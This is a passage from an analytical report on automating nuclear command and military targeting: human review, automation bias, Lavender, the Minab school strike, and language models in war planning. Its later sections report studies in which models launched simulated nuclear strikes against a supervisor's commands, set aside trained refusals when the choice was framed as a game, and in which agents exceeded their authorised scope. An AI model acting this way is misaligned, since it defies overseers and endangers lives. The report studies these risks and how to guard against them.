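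Britain can also retaliate after an attack has destroyed its government, without relying on sensors. Each prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, which they are to open if this happens. The letter may order them to retaliate or not to, and a submarine's crew can launch without an unlocking code from outside. The prime minister therefore makes the decision in advance, without knowing what the war will be like.

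A 2022 North Korean law requires the country's forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear weapons. This could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or that officers have standing orders to do so. Either way, the threat may deter an attack on Kim Jong Un, but a conventional strike on his headquarters, or a false report of one, could start a nuclear war.

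Faster missiles are reducing the time a US President would have to decide how to respond to an attack. For this reason, two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in 2019 that the United States build its own automated response using artificial intelligence. But submarines already make retaliation possible after a surprise attack, and an automatic response would add a new way for a sensor or software fault to cause a war.

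### What governments have promised

No nuclear-armed state says it wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, but these states' commitments cover different parts of the process.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This was the first joint statement of its kind by the United States and China. The statement covers only the decision, so software could still produce the warning, rank the options and recommend one. It also doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance.

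France and Britain have a broader policy, which promises human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Including "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis, where the false alarms of the Cold War arose. But each government can choose which actions count as "critical", and an officer could satisfy the requirement for "involvement" by approving every output of a warning program.

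The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 has nearly the same scope, but it is policy, which a later administration can replace. American law is narrower. In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute the President's decisions. This provision applies from the President's order onward and does not address how software may shape the order itself. A stricter bill of 2023 would have barred funding for an autonomous system to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law in that Congress.

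At a UN disarmament debate in October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, stated India's position that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the US-China statement, this principle covers only that decision, so it is weaker than the headline.

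The other nuclear-armed states mostly rely on rules about who can authorise a launch. Russian doctrine reserves the decision for the president, and in Pakistan it belongs to a National Command Authority under the prime minister. These rules do not limit the software that advises the decision-maker or, in Russia's case, specify Perimeter's role. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

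### The United Nations votes

In 2025, six countries without nuclear weapons (Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico) tried to turn these separate statements into a common standard. They sponsored a draft United Nations resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). A committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

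On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents, including six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear weapon state supported the text. By elimination, China abstained, and so did India and Pakistan if they were counting all nine nuclear-armed states.

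The UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, with or without AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not binding, although it uses the word "demands". The Assembly did not define control or oversight, so a person who is only on the loop arguably has oversight.

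A vote against this text is poor evidence that a state plans to automate nuclear launches. Britain and France had already promised much of what it calls for. They neither opposed nor abstained on a broader resolution about military AI, which passed the same day by 167 votes to 5, so their objection seems to have been specific to the nuclear text. They may have objected to its scope, because communication networks have relayed and sorted messages automatically for decades and a government could find it hard to say which of those functions lack human control. The text also links the subject to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which the nuclear-armed states resist in other votes.

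In June 2026, governments and nongovernmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI in general. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that this was the UN's first meeting of its kind. Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for the Assembly's autumn 2026 session. The committee usually votes on its drafts from late October.

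Perimeter is a useful test of all these wordings. If Hoffman is right about the three officers, a government could operate it and still claim to keep human control over the decision. The officers would choose whether to launch, but everything they knew about the attack would come from the sensors. The Franco-British wording comes closest to ruling this out, because it also covers the actions that inform a decision. Even under that wording, a rival could not inspect the bunker to check what the officers could see or whether they were allowed to refuse to launch.

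## Human approval when machines set the pace

The officers in Perimeter's bunker might have many minutes to decide what to do, but a ship's crew under missile attack may have less than one. If the crew only has time to press the button, it cannot catch mistakes, so its approval is a formality even when the weapon cannot fire without it.

### How much time a missile leaves

A missile that skims the waves comes over a ship's radar horizon at roughly 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it arrives after:

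25,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 83 seconds

The crew cannot spend all of that deciding. Suppose that the radar and computers need 10 seconds to establish a track, and the launcher needs 5 seconds after the order to fire. The interceptor flies at 900 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship. The missile reaches that distance after 73 seconds, and the interceptor takes about 3 seconds to get there. People therefore have:

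73 − 3 − 5 − 10 = 55 seconds

The result depends heavily on the missile's speed, the distance at which a sensor first detects it, and whether the crew wants time for a second shot. The table's second row allows 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit.

| Situation | Seconds until impact | Seconds left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, detected at 25 km, one shot | 83 | 55 |
| 300 m/s, detected at 25 km, time for a second shot | 83 | 37 |
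| 900 m/s, detected at 25 km, one shot | 28 | 6 |
| 300 m/s, detected by an aircraft at 100 km, one shot | 333 | 305 |

In 55 seconds, an operator can read the track, ask another station a question and report to the captain. If four missiles arrive together and the captain approves each shot separately, the captain has less than 14 seconds per missile. In six seconds, an operator can press a button but has no time to gather information. The best remedy is to detect the missile earlier, as the last row shows. An aircraft with a good radar gives the crew about four extra minutes without any change to the weapon or its rules.

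The enemy sets the ship's deadline, but armed forces set many others themselves. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. An allied intelligence team, none of whom the authorising officer has met, spent 16 hours building the case, 640 times as long as the officer has to check it. Missing the 90-second deadline may let a target escape, a less serious result than the sinking that may follow a late decision on the ship.

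### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

More time does not guarantee a better decision. Captain Will Rogers of the USS Vincennes had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that an aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire at it. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the shootdown for the Navy, and the US Department of Defense published his report as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

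Iran Air Flight 655 had left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, for a half-hour flight to Dubai. The USS Vincennes was chasing Iranian gunboats in Iranian waters at the time, according to *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. The ship's Aegis system detected the airliner soon after take-off and tracked it correctly, recording that it was climbing and replying with a civilian identification code.

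The crew instead told the captain that the aircraft might be an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. One operator had reported a military code associated with the F-14. Fogarty thought the operator had probably left his query aimed at the airport as the airliner flew on, and a military aircraft there had answered it. After someone announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, the crew kept using that label. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable but did not find it. An officer did warn that the contact might be a commercial aircraft.

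In the last minutes, operators also reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The large screens in the operations room showed its position but not its height. To learn whether it was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a small display, wait, and read it again. In a 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Kristen Dotterway suggested another possible source of this mistaken report. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant Navy aircraft that was descending, so anyone who entered the old number would have read out the Navy aircraft's height.

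Rogers authorised the shot. He had told his superior, the commander of the American task force in the region, that he intended to fire if the aircraft came within 20 miles, and the commander agreed but told him to warn it first. The airliner did not answer the radio warnings. Rogers held fire as it passed the 20-mile mark, then ordered two missiles fired when it was 9 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Two levels of command had authorised the shot, but both officers relied on the same mistaken reports.

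The errors also reached the public. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares this with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft was climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour and had stayed inside the corridor.

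Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that a captain who relied only on its data might not have fired. He blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit new data to the attack they expected. Fogarty was a Navy officer judging the Navy's most important combat system, so some suspicion is reasonable, but the recordings support his account of what the system measured. They do not show that it presented the measurements well. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators.

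Crews in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns accepted a false label from the software, whereas people on the Vincennes added the false label themselves. An authorisation step can therefore introduce an error as well as remove one. An automatic rule limited to fast, low-flying contacts with no valid IFF reply would not have fired on the airliner.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that operators sometimes trust a machine too much, but not how often. Experimenters can measure the rate because they know which of the machine's outputs are wrong.

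In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that announced most events they had to respond to, and the other half watched the gauges without help. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the other students on the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right.

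A person relying on a machine can make errors of omission, missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, acting on a false alarm. Requiring a person to approve every strike guards only against errors of commission, and only if that person looks at something besides the machine's recommendation.

Professionals, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, make similar errors. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about half of the automation failures, and they shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never displayed. An operator's own account of how carefully he or she checked a target may therefore be unreliable.

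For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, after which they could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

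In one survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse if it teaches soldiers what a system can do without giving them practice in catching its errors. But the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a course would have this effect. Its respondents were also ordinary adults with no commander waiting for an answer.

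*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments in which participants briefly saw images from a simulated drone, identified people as enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot or virtual agent then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

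They had some excuse for relying on the advice, because they did not know it was random and, with the images gone, had no way to find out. A person who is wrong 30 per cent of the time also has good reason to listen to a competent adviser. An officer approving a target on a screen is in a similar position if the screen shows only the recommendation and the data that produced it.

### Reviewing a thousand targets

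A reviewer's source of information can greatly affect how many wrong targets are approved. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If a reviewer who sees the same data as the software catches 20 per cent of the errors, 80 remain. If a reviewer with an independent source, such as a new photograph or a separate report, catches 80 per cent, 20 remain. Suppose each reviewer also mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of the 900 correct targets, or 90.

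| Review | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Same data as the software | 80 | 810 | 9% |
| Independent source | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

Officers who review the list with the same data hardly improve it, because 90 of the 110 targets they reject are correct. An army could report that its officers had rejected more than a tenth of the machine's proposals even though their review was a poor check.

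At 20 seconds a target, the review takes:

1,000 × 20 = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours, which is less than a shift. Independent checks of 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of work for one office but a small part of the cost of bombing 1,000 places. Buildings do not move, so a force that reviews each one for 20 seconds has usually chosen to do so.

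A second reviewer may not help much. If there were 100 errors and each reviewer caught 20 per cent, 80 would remain after the first review and 64 after the second, provided the reviewers worked independently. But if both look at the same screen, the second will tend to miss what the first missed, and the number will stay close to 80.

Improving the software is often more effective than adding reviewers. If only ten of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, an inattentive reviewer who caught just one would leave nine errors, fewer than the 20 that the independent check left on the worse list. But a reviewer who sees one error in every 100 cases gets used to approving and will be slow to notice if the software becomes less accurate in a new city or war.

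### Lavender

The best-known allegation that review became a formality concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, even though a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilians to be killed in a strike on a junior militant.

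The army acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied that the system selects people for attack and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The Cove quotes the army as saying that such systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and that the published figures were "baseless in fact".

Later writers often leave out the army's denial. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) states the 20-second figure as fact and argues that the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can weaken when officers face too many targets. The argument is plausible, but disputed figures from one war are weak evidence for it. The officers who made the claims had served in the units they described and risked punishment for talking, and their accounts agreed in important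 respects. The army has better records and an obvious interest in denying the claims.

If the officers were right, the check could catch very little. Confirming that a target is male would reveal a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old telephone. On a list of 37,000, an error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The Cove article argues that a written procedure is needed whether the list held 37,000 names or 3,700, and whether 10 per cent or 1 per cent were wrong. That is fair as a point about procedure, but across those figures the number of people wrongly marked ranges from 37 to 3,700.

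The army could settle much of this with its own records. The times at which officers opened and approved each file would show how long they spent on it, and the share they rejected would show whether they ever disagreed with the system. Neither would show that the analysts had consulted an independent source, so an investigator would also need to see which files the analysts opened.

### The school at Minab

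On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, on land that was once part of it. Many commentators have blamed artificial intelligence or an old target list, but the official evidence is stronger for one explanation than for the other.

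The Pentagon has published no findings on the school strike. In early March, officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible but had not reached a final conclusion (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had reached the same view. Two days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, which had run the operation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

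In mid-October the results were still secret. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* quotes a Pentagon official as saying the investigation was continuing, although other officials described it as nearly complete for months.

The main published finding is from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which said on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, American forces had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not adequately verify it. The mission also found that they had failed to update their targeting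 intelligence, and judged this worse than negligence because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. It found no evidence of military use.

Commercial satellite images support part of this. They show walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. The change was therefore visible in satellite images, but they don't show which images the planners used.

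The evidence about AI is weaker. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. They said that an old record still classed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that somebody entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and that staff expected the software to flag stale information. They did not claim that Maven had mistaken the school for a barracks. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

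If the officials are right, this was an error of omission like those in Skitka's experiment. The software raised no alarm, and people took that as a sign that someone or something had checked. One analyst had independently noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

According to the same officials, little review remained. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier wars. Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school. Such a review was not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

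The published evidence therefore points to a failure to verify the target and update the intelligence. It does not yet establish that AI caused the strike, because that claim rests on anonymous accounts of an unpublished report. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already found anomalies. Some targeting experts quoted by NDTV would also have software compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps. That could be a useful independent check if the map is current, and it would take a computer less than the 20 seconds a hurried officer spends.

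### Approval against veto

A system with a human in the loop acts only if a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person vetoes the action. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed approval and veto as neighbouring levels on a ten-step scale of automation in 1978. The two give the same results when the person examines every proposal properly. If the person runs out of time, the action goes ahead only under the veto arrangement.

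Suppose a team with an independent source reviews only 700 of the 1,000 proposals before the deadline. As before, a tenth of the proposals are wrong, and the team catches 80 per cent of the errors it sees and rejects 10 per cent of the correct targets.

| Arrangement | What happens to the 300 unexamined proposals | Wrong targets attacked | Correct targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No attack | 14 | 333 |
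| Veto | Attack | 44 | 63 |

Approval is clearly better if the proposals are buildings in a town, because most missed targets will still be there tomorrow. But if they are contacts that may be missiles heading for a ship, 333 misses would be a disaster, and a crew would rather accept the 44 mistakes. This is a strong reason to use a veto for close defence, but not to extend it to attacks on land. A force could program the weapon to act without human approval only against fast objects on a collision course.

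A veto also requires the operator to notice the attack, find a reason to object and act before the time expires. Approval can become a habit. An officer who has pressed "approve" 400 times that day may press it again without reading, which is no check at all, although the records show a human decision each time. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisages a move towards AI that starts actions under human monitoring, which would make the weaknesses of the veto more important.

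Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that both arrangements give people the wrong role. In their view, the popular demand for "meaningful human control" is based on the assumption that the machine has little autonomy and that someone manages each of its actions. They would treat the machine more like a subordinate unit. The commander would state the purpose, set limits and the acceptable risk, and monitor progress, as commanders already do with human officers under what armies call mission command.

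This describes fast operations more honestly than a promise that someone will study every shot. But mission command depends on trust built between commander and subordinate in training, and on the subordinate's judgement. A lieutenant who finds children's paintings in the windows of a supposed barracks will usually stop and call headquarters, even if nobody told him to look for them. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Their approach therefore has people do most of their checking before the operation and relies on limits built into the machine for the rest.

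### What a real check needs

The reviewer first needs enough time to change the outcome. This is best measured by taking the time left after sensing, communication and launch, and dividing it by the number of decisions. If a commander halves that time, or doubles the number of decisions without adding reviewers, human review becomes a weaker safeguard even though no rule has changed.

The reviewer also needs information that did not pass through the system that made the proposal. Rogers's superior had a veto but no separate information about the aircraft. An article in The Cove proposes that a legal officer first ask whether the target looks lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", and then where the recommendation's data came from. It also suggests that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence and the source of its data, and that the commander repeat each before approving.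 Reading aloud slows people down and leaves a record, but the question about independent evidence is more valuable because a commander can repeat a false number perfectly.

Armed forces that want officers to use their authority to refuse need to protect those who refuse in good faith, even when the target turns out to be genuine. In May 1987, the captain of the USS Stark did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft in the Gulf. The aircraft launched two missiles that killed 37 of his sailors, and the Navy reprimanded him and ended his career. Fourteen months later, Rogers fired at an airliner in the same waters, and the Navy disciplined nobody. Each decision may have been defensible on its own facts, but any captain could see that the Navy had punished only the failure to fire. Stanislav Petrov, who reported the Soviet missile warning of 1983 as false, recalled being reprimanded for his paperwork.

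The system should default to the less harmful error. For a school, a house or an unidentified man, that means no attack unless a person approves it. This rule has little downside when the attack can wait, and it removes the advantage of rushing the reviewer, because an unfinished review stops the strike.

An armed force can test whether its reviewers are catching errors. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and count how many the staff detect. A targeting centre could similarly add target proposals it knows to be wrong to its lists, with a separate lock so that approving one cannot lead to a strike. If reviewers caught 10 out of 50, their estimated catch rate would be 20 per cent, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33 per cent. A commander who saw that figure could no longer claim that human approval was an adequate safeguard. The test has to include realistic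 mistakes, such as a former barracks that is now a school, because reviewers will easily catch absurd ones.

Some weapons cannot meet these conditions at the moment of firing. A crew with six seconds to act has no time to get independent information, and holding fire is not safe. People can still check the earlier decision to switch on automatic mode. The officer who makes that decision may have several minutes to ask whether friendly aircraft or airliners are nearby, and can refuse.

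## Language models in threat analysis and planning

An officer with several minutes to decide still has to find out what is happening, and may start with a summary from a language model. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is a learned component that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of one. It can summarise intelligence reports, rank the threats in them or draft a plan. American forces already use such models in war. According to CBS News, the Pentagon kept using models from the AI company Anthropic in Iran during its dispute with the company.

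The main attraction of language models is speed. Earlier software had already greatly reduced the staff needed for targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that an American corps used Maven to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003, though this comparison doesn't measure accuracy.

Language models are harder to constrain than the classifiers in a drone. A rule can compare a classifier's score with a threshold, but no simple rule can test whether a paragraph written by a language model is fair. The model's instructions and data are both text, so a sentence in a captured document may affect it much as an order from its owner would. Language models also usually select words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

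Some of those answers will be false. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues from a theorem in computer science that this is unavoidable. A model performs a limited number of operations per token, so it cannot reliably do a task that needs more operations than its tokens allow. Models can partly overcome this limit by writing out more steps or passing a calculation to other software. Sikka's argument is therefore a good reason not to have a language model calculate a missile's path by itself, but it is little help in estimating how often one will misreport a document.

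### Three kinds of rule

Suppose a headquarters wants to stop its planning software from sending drones across a border. It could write "never send a drone across the border" in the prompt, the text that the language model receives before it starts work. The model's developer could train it to refuse such requests. Or a programmer could place separate software between the model and the drones that rejects any route crossing the border. People call all three of these "rules", but only the separate software is a hard-coded constraint.

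| | Prompt instruction | Trained refusal | Enforced permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the text the model reads | In the numbers that training adjusted | In separate software |
| Who sets it | The user or the system's builder | The model's developer | The system's builder |
| If the model still produces a forbidden route | The drone flies it | The drone flies it | The software blocks it |
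| How to check it | Try many prompts | Try many prompts | Read the code and test it |

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which language models governed invented countries, subject to both a prompt instruction and an enforced permission. The researchers instructed each model in its prompt to take no more than three actions a turn, not counting messages. They did not strictly enforce this limit, but the models mostly complied. The simulation prevented a country without nuclear weapons from launching a nuclear attack, whatever its model wrote.

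A ban on nuclear strikes must hold every time. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Those commands were evidently only text, since the simulation did not block the strikes.

Trained refusals depend on how someone words the request. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reports that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the same decision appeared as a move in a board game. Taking part is reasonable if the scenario is a game, but a model often has no way to find out whether it is.

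Safety training still makes a large difference. Rivera and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Base, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without that training. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear attacks, compared with about 0.2 per cent or less for the four models with safety training.

An enforced permission is a kind of runtime monitor and has the same weaknesses, such as relying on a correct map of the border. It is hard-coded only if ordinary software checks it. If a second language model judges whether each plan breaks the rules, the check is a learned component. Limits outside the model matter most for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating other software. In tests in 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope.

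### A planning system in fixed stages

A builder can combine enforced permissions with authorisation steps by dividing the work into stages. The table describes a hypothetical system for a headquarters responsible for one district.

| Stage | What the model may read | What it may do | Who must approve | What the system logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Reports on the district | Search, but not edit | Nobody | Every search and every document opened |
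| Summarise | The documents it found | Write a summary that cites a source for each sentence | Intelligence officer | The summary, its sources and the model's version |
| Rank | Approved summaries | List up to ten threats in order | Intelligence officer | The list and any changes to it |
| Draft | The approved list, available forces and no-strike list | Write up to three plans | Planning and legal officers | Every draft, including rejected ones |
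| Order | Nothing | Nothing | Commander | The plan, the commander's name and the time |

In the last stage, ordinary software sends the order without the model's involvement, and only if the plan carries the commander's digital signature. If the model changes even one word of the plan after the commander signs it, the signature becomes invalid.

These stages prevent some serious failures, because the model cannot alter a source report, skip the legal officer or give an order to a drone. After a bad strike, investigators can see which documents the model opened and which draft the commander signed. Illia Pashkov, the founder of an AI company, told Defense One that the danger is a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". The hypothetical system has all three, but it can still lead the commander to bomb the wrong building.

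### A true summary that misleads

Suppose 300 reports cover the district, and 12 of them concern one building. The eight older ones describe it as an enemy headquarters, but the four recent ones say that the soldiers have left and families have moved in. The model writes that "multiple sources identify the building as a headquarters" and cites three of the older reports.

The intelligence officer opens the three reports, finds that they support the sentence, and approves it. Every later stage relies on that summary. The building goes near the top of the threat list. The model drafts an air strike, an artillery strike and a raid, and the legal officer assesses them as attacks on a headquarters. The commander picks the air strike. The model has stayed within its permissions, the log is complete, and four people have given their approval.

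Citations let an officer check what a summary includes, but not what it leaves out. Reading a random sample of reports helps only a little. If the officer reads 20 of the 300, the chance of finding at least one of the four recent reports is:

1 − (280/300 × 279/299 × 278/298 × 277/297) ≈ 0.24, or 24 per cent

A better check is to have ordinary search software list every report that contains the building's coordinates, because this does not depend on the model's selection of what is relevant. If the reports record the coordinates properly, the officer gets all 12 relevant reports and can read them in 24 minutes, at two minutes each, whereas reading all 300 would take ten hours.

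The range of plans a model offers can be slanted too. All three drafts involve attacking the building, and none includes watching it for another day. Automation bias makes a busy commander less likely to notice the missing option. A model that tended to draft attacks could therefore influence a war without having permission to start one.

### Simulated crises, 2024

Researchers have looked for this tendency by putting models in charge of imaginary governments. Rivera and colleagues ran 150 simulations, ten for each combination of five models and three opening situations. In each simulation, eight countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack.

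To score the results, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity, x, and gave each a score of:

2ˣ − 4

A peaceful gesture (x = 1) scores −2, posturing (x = 3) scores 4, and a nuclear attack (x = 6) scores 60. Each country's daily score was added up, and the totals were averaged across the eight countries.

Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 was the most aggressive of the models with safety training. Its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the situation that began without a conflict, and it launched an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any situation.

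The scores depend heavily on their weights, which count one nuclear attack as equal to 15 acts of posturing, so the counts of attacks are easier to interpret. The prompts also gave some countries aggressive aims, such as regaining lost territory. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete. The most useful finding for a planner is that escalation was erratic, with some scores rising by more than half in a single day for no clear reason.

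### Payne's 21 games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer contests between two invented nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne scored the 30 possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

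In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved some concession, even when it was losing. The lack of concessions is arguably the more worrying result for planning software, because a model that never chooses concessions might also never offer them to a commander as options.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all six wins would fall among those eight games would be about 3 per cent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the deadline may not be the cause either. The games with deadlines also had different plots, such as a regime about to fall, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

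He concludes that safety training probably sets a threshold that enough pressure can overcome, not an absolute limit. This fits the results, though he had no access to OpenAI's training methods. Such a threshold would be a serious problem in a planning system, since military plans nearly always have deadlines.

Payne is less clear about how the three cases of all-out nuclear war came about. In his main text, he writes that Gemini chose one of them, and that the other two happened when the simulation's random accidents escalated GPT-5.2's actions beyond the level it had chosen. But in several footnotes, he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

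A high rate of nuclear use in Payne's games might come from their design as much as from the models. The games had a winner, Payne gave the models the roles of leaders, one of them inclined to take risks, and no human players faced the same scenarios. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that included human players and found that models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He agrees that his scenarios are artificial and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

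### Asking the same question five times

A much larger test replaced the games with single questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, work at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. (This is Benjamin Jensen, not the law professor who wrote about precautions.) They used 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about escalation, and varied the country and some of the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times:

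9,514 × 8 × 5 = 380,560 responses

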